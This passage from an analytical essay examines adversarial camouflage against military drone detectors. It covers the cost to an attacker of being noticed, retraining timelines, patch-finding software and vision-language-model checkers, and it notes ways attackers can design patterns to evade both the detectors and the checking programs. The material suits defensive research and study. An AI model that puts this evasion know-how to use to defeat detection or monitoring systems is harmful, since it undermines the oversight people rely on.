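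The comparison between the second and third trucks matters most. If reviewers query both equally often, the designed pattern raises no more suspicion than an unfamiliar camouflage does, and an army could remove that suspicion by making the pattern standard issue. The researchers would have to paint real trucks, since a texture edited into the video might look wrong for reasons unrelated to the design.

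Studies would also need to record four reactions separately. A reviewer might miss the truck, mistake it for a civilian one, report it as an ordinary army truck, or report it and add that something about it looks strange. In the third case, the truck is identified but the pattern stays secret. Surveys of naturalness combine all four reactions into a single rating.

Half of the reviewers would see the video with the detector's real output, which fails to mark the test truck, and half would see the video alone. Comparing the two groups would show whether the missing mark makes people overlook a truck they would otherwise have reported. Varying the time allowed for each clip would show how much a hurried operator misses that an analyst with more time would catch.

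The hardest part is finding enough reviewers. Once a reviewer has queried one strange truck, they will look at the next one differently, so only the first test truck gives a clean result. The researchers would need about 610 reviewers for each kind of paint to have the usual 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a query rate of 20 per cent from one of 14 per cent, and few armies could spare that many. They would need only about 45 for each kind to distinguish 40 per cent from 14 per cent, or 180 for all four kinds, before dividing them further by time limit or detector output. A study of that size could show whether a pattern is clearly suspicious, but it would miss a small increase in suspicion that might still matter to an army painting thousands of trucks.

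At the end, the researchers could tell the reviewers about the patterns and ask them to check a second set of clips. If the reviewers could then reliably pick out the adversarial trucks, but not the ones with random shapes, the pattern would have looked ordinary only to people who didn't know to look for it.

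## What it costs an attacker to be noticed

A garish pattern can fool a detector on the day but fail later, when people notice it. Suppose the detector misses a striped truck carrying ammunition and nobody is watching the drone's video. The ammunition arrives, but an analyst may open the recording a week later. Another truck in the same paint may burn beside a road where someone can examine the wreck. People on the owner's own side may also post pictures, which seems to be how most of the world learned about Russia's striped trucks. Newdick published close-ups of both designs within days of the first photographs. Few people would bother to photograph a truck with slightly unusual brown blotches.

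### From a photograph to a new detector

After noticing the pattern, the defender collects pictures of it, labels the trucks in them, retrains the detector and sends the new version to its drones. The attacker, who can't see any of this, keeps using the pattern until losses rise, then looks for another.

In their RAND report, Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a software fix takes days to weeks, installing it takes hours, and training people in new procedures takes weeks. They give no figure for discovering an attack, which they call "highly variable". They think that once the defender has found an attack, it is often trivial to update the model against that particular example. They compare this contest to the one over radio and radar in the Second World War, when it mattered how quickly each side realised that the enemy had defeated one of its devices and how quickly it replaced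 that device.

If they are right, a pattern's appearance matters most before the defender notices it, a stage that could last for months. Suppose, as an invented example, that a fix takes 10 days once the defender notices the pattern. Garish paint noticed after 2 days would work for 12 days, while an ordinary-looking pattern noticed after 40 days would work for 50, about four times as long.

The difference in protection can be greater still, because painting takes time. An army that paints 50 trucks a day and sends each one out at once will have painted 600 by the time the garish pattern stops working. Those trucks will have been protected for an average of 6 days each, or 3,600 truck-days in total. With the ordinary-looking pattern, the army finishes all 1,000 trucks and gets an average of 40 days from each, or 40,000 truck-days, 11 times as much. It could narrow the gap by hiding the painted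 trucks until the whole fleet was ready, but some would then be out of use for almost three weeks.

An ordinary appearance helps an attacker less if the defender routinely adds every missed truck to the detector's training data. The retrained detector may then recognise the attacker's pattern even if nobody worked out why it missed those trucks. But someone still has to find the missed trucks, and random checks of pictures the detector didn't flag turn up very few.

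A defender who suspects that the attacker has stolen its model can also replace it. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this in which the defender splits its training data, trains a separate model on each part and keeps the extra models as spares. Under an attack by someone without access to the model, three models, each trained on a third of the data, got 10 to 12 per cent of pictures right, compared with 18 per cent for one trained on all of it. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest keeping spares only where theft is likely.

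### How long a dazzle design lasts

In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Humphreys said that any specific paint job would have "a brief shelf life". People can easily recognize the vehicles despite the paint, so they can label the pictures, but the software would need retraining on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles. Russia could then change the paint, requiring the software to be retrained again. Neither Humphreys nor his laboratory's summary, the Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), specified how many days "brief" meant.

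Collecting thousands of images may be easier than it sounds. One pass over a convoy produces hundreds of frames, although near-identical frames are less useful for training a detector than pictures of different trucks in different places. Newdick also notes that developers can train these systems quickly in a digital environment. Ukraine could therefore render striped trucks on a computer, much as the designer of an adversarial pattern does, instead of waiting for more real ones.

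RFE/RL suggests that the swirling design may show that Russia's patterns are already evolving. But both designs appeared within days of each other, so the swirls were unlikely to be a response to retraining. Russian units were more likely trying several ideas at once. A spokesperson for Brave1 told RFE/RL that the Russians were continuously testing new camouflage and Ukraine was continuously adapting, but would not discuss specifics.

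Newdick raises the possibility that Ukraine could go beyond restoring the detector's old performance and train drones to look for the paint itself. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like it, so the drones could treat anything painted that way as hostile. The stripes would then protect a truck less than plain green paint. They would also help drones tell military trucks from civilian ones on a shared road, a problem De Cubber described. The detector would still need to learn to distinguish a striped truck from a zebra crossing, and Russia could paint stripes on wrecks so that Ukraine wastes $6,000 drones on them.

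An ordinary-looking pattern is harder to find with a trained detector. If it uses the army's usual colours and shapes, people may struggle to label the trucks that carry it, and without those labels they can't easily train the detector.

### Can new patterns exhaust the defender?

However, Newdick also writes that it is unclear how hard it would be to overcome "infinite" dazzle patterns. He cites Schuyler Moore's point that programmers could spend a lot of time on computer vision for very little gain, because the next pattern would undo their work. A crew with white paint can probably change a truck's appearance in an afternoon, while RAND estimates that a fix takes days to weeks.

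The crew has to repaint every truck, while the programmers make one fix and send it to thousands of drones within hours. Retraining may also help against patterns the software has never seen, in which case each new design would work for less time than the last.

Most of the evidence on what an attacker loses by being noticed comes from programs that look for adversarial patches. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, collected 94 kinds of patch and used them to retrain three such programs, which find a patch and cover it before a detector looks for people. They then tried two patches from outside the collection. Against one of them, AdvCloak, retraining raised the detector's average precision from 4 to 71 per cent with one program, from 52 to 73 per cent with another, and only from 18 to 22 per cent with the third. Retraining on varied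 patches can therefore help a great deal against a new one, but the defender can't count on it.

Training on a single pattern helps less. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained programs to tell clean pictures from pictures with one particular patch. On new pictures of the same patch, the best program was right about 99 per cent of the time. On nine other patches, that program lost much of its accuracy, and a different program had the best average, at 80 per cent for one collection of photographs and 77 per cent for another. They warn that high scores on known patches can give "a false sense of security".

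Moore's argument therefore seems weakest for hand-painted designs, which probably work only because they are unfamiliar. Once a detector has trained on stripes, swirls and spots, the next design may not differ much from its training data. An attacker who computes each new pattern against the updated detector could keep evading it for longer, but would need a copy of that detector, or a good substitute, each time.

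### Reflectors on a radar picture

In a simulated test, RAND researchers found that metal reflectors made a detector worse at recognising vehicles in radar images. They also measured the recovery from this attack, and few studies measure both.

They scored the detector by mean average precision, which rewards it for finding real targets and for giving them higher scores than its mistakes. Suppose the pictures contain four tanks and the detector makes four reports. In order of confidence, they are right, right, wrong and right, and it misses the last tank. Precision is the share of reports so far that are right, so it is 1 at the first tank found, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The missed tank counts as 0:

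$$\text{average precision} = \frac{1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0}{4} \approx 0.69$$

Mean average precision is the average of this figure across all vehicle types. RAND's test counted a report as correct only if the rectangle was accurate and the detector named the right type.

| Radar images | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors on the vehicles | 32% |
| Reflectors on the vehicles, after retraining | 56% |

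Retraining recovered 24 of the 25 points that the reflectors had taken away. This was a fairly easy case, because the reflector was always at the centre of the vehicle and the detector could learn its position. Zhang and colleagues expect that a large enough reflector, or several together, could hide a scene completely, though they did not test this. Retraining would not help then, because the detector can't learn to find something that the radar image doesn't show.

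They still call reflectors a poor tactical choice, partly because the bright spots draw attention and may trigger a human review. Reflectors also allow much less variation in design than paint does, since a reflector has to show up as a bright spot to work at all. Anyone using one therefore risks attracting a reviewer at once and losing the effect on the software a few weeks later.

### Software that looks for the pattern

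A second program could look for signs of an adversarial pattern in every picture where the detector reports nothing. A pattern that hides a truck from the detector might then reveal it to the second program, even where no person is watching.

Adam Van Etten, a data scientist at IQT Labs in the United States, tested how easily a detector could find adversarial patches in satellite pictures. He pasted ten patches from two earlier papers into the pictures at random sizes and positions, then trained a detector to find them. It achieved an F1 of 0.999, on a scale from 0 to 1 where both misses and false alarms lower the score. Van Etten argues in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage* that if patches are this easy to find, it hardly matters whether they confuse an aircraft detector.

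The test used the same ten patches as the training, so it shows what happens after an attacker's design becomes known. His full paper, *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, includes a harder test on drone pictures with 24 patches, only ten of which the patch detector had trained on. The patch detector averaged 0.68 across all 24, while an ordinary detector scored 0.55 at finding unaltered vehicles. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were easier to find.

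Two black-and-white patches almost escaped detection, with scores of 0.13 and 0.12. One also hid vehicles better than any other patch in the set, cutting the ordinary detector's score from 0.55 to 0.25. Van Etten suspects that they nearly escaped because they looked so different from the coloured patches used in training. The names of two training patches suggest that those were grey too, so colour may not be the whole explanation. The two black-and-white patches seem to have been unlike what the software had learned to look for, but nothing suggests that they looked ordinary to people.

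### Do natural-looking patterns escape too?

Zheng and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. The table shows results for NAPGuard, one of the better patch-finding programs in their study, before they retrained it. Average precision measures person detection, so a lower figure means the patch hides people better. The middle column shows how closely the area NAPGuard marked matched the real patch.

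| Patch | Average precision without NAPGuard | Match with the real patch | Average precision with NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA (conspicuous) | 37% | 77% | 79% |
| AdvPatch (conspicuous) | 34% | 65% | 74% |
| TC-EGA (conspicuous) | 44% | 49% | 68% |
| GNAP (natural-looking) | 73% | 11% | 81% |
| DM-NAP (natural-looking) | 71% | 35% | 74% |

The natural-looking patches were much harder to find than the conspicuous ones, but much worse at hiding people. With NAPGuard running, they did no better overall, and the most effective patch was a conspicuous one. A designer who makes a patch less effective so that it looks natural may therefore gain nothing against a defender who checks for patches. Retraining on the larger collection raised average precision under both natural-looking patches to between 85 and 86 per cent.

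"Natural-looking" here can mean a picture of a dog, which would not pass for army paint. Zheng and colleagues also leave patterns printed on clothes or cars to future work. Most of these programs were trained on patches with clear edges, but a camouflage scheme that covers a whole truck has no square edge to detect.

Attackers can also design a pattern to fool the checker as well as the detector. Zheng and colleagues found that such patterns could defeat many of the checking programs. PAD, one of the more resistant programs, took about 30 seconds per picture. A single computer would therefore need about five weeks to check one day's 100,000 image tiles from the earlier example. Other resistant programs look for properties that help patches work, such as unusually strong responses inside the neural network. An attacker can suppress those properties, but doing so weakens the pattern.

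Distance also makes patches harder for the defender to find. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), NAPGuard's average precision at finding patches was 99 per cent on one standard set of pictures but only 43 to 58 per cent on high-resolution pictures, where it did poorly on small objects. Another defence, PAD, mistook buildings behind pedestrians for patches. Trucks in aerial pictures are often small too, although a pattern that the camera can barely resolve may not fool the object detector either.

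### Checks on satellite pictures

Zaveri and Maiya (2026), in a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, tested software checks on satellite imagery. *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery* compares 20 models on authentic pictures and three kinds of manipulation: patches, small pixel changes and content made by an image generator. The models had the most trouble telling authentic pictures from those with subtle pixel changes. Patches and generated content were generally easier to recognise, provided that the test pictures resembled the training ones. The models did worse on new variants and on pictures from other sources, and Zaveri and Maiya caution that a good benchmark result does not guarantee reliable screening in practice.

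This gives an attacker who can alter image files a reason to make invisible changes, which are hard for both people and software to find. It is less relevant to an attacker who uses paint. A photograph of a painted truck is authentic, so a program that correctly detects file tampering will not flag it. The defender would need a different program that checks whether the truck itself looks wrong.

### Asking a vision-language model

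A defender could ask a vision-language model, the kind of multimodal model that the repainted vehicles in photographs fooled, whether a picture has been attacked. Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Lag, RAG*, tested several of these models on a set of pictures, half of which contained a patch, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Simply asking whether a picture had been attacked gave 58 per cent accuracy. Telling the model to look first for irregular regions gave 91 per cent. The best method searched a database for known patches that resembled parts of the picture, then showed the model those patches and some attacked pictures. Google's Gemini 2.0 was right 98 per cent of the time with this method. Newer models may do better when simply asked.

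Even an error rate of 2 per cent produces many false alarms when patterns are rare. In the tile example, the detector misses 160 patterned trucks and finds nothing in 98,800 empty tiles. A checker that is right 98 per cent of the time on both groups would flag about 157 of the trucks and 1,976 of the empty tiles. Reviewers would have to open about 14 flagged tiles for each truck they found, compared with more than 600 if they checked tiles at random.

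The checker would do worse against a pattern that blends in. Kazoom and colleagues report that their method can fail when a patch matches a noisy background. It also needs a database that represents the attacks used against it. The instruction to look for irregular regions has a similar weakness, because good camouflage in the army's own colours may not look irregular.

A pattern that looks ordinary to people also has some advantage against software, but software can miss patterns that people notice. People accept paint that resembles what they have seen before, so anyone would notice a truck in a completely new, garish design. A program trained on known attacks might miss it, because the program flags only patterns that resemble those attacks.

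Another kind of checker learns only from normal pictures. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) describes one that uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. The checker records how unaltered pictures match a set of text prompts, then flags pictures whose matches are unusual. It can identify changes that people would hardly notice, without knowing the type of attack. If the method also worked on paint, it might flag a truck that looked ordinary to every reviewer. But normal trucks in Ukraine have cages, nets, mud and hurried repairs, and a checker trained to accept all of those might also miss an adversarial pattern.
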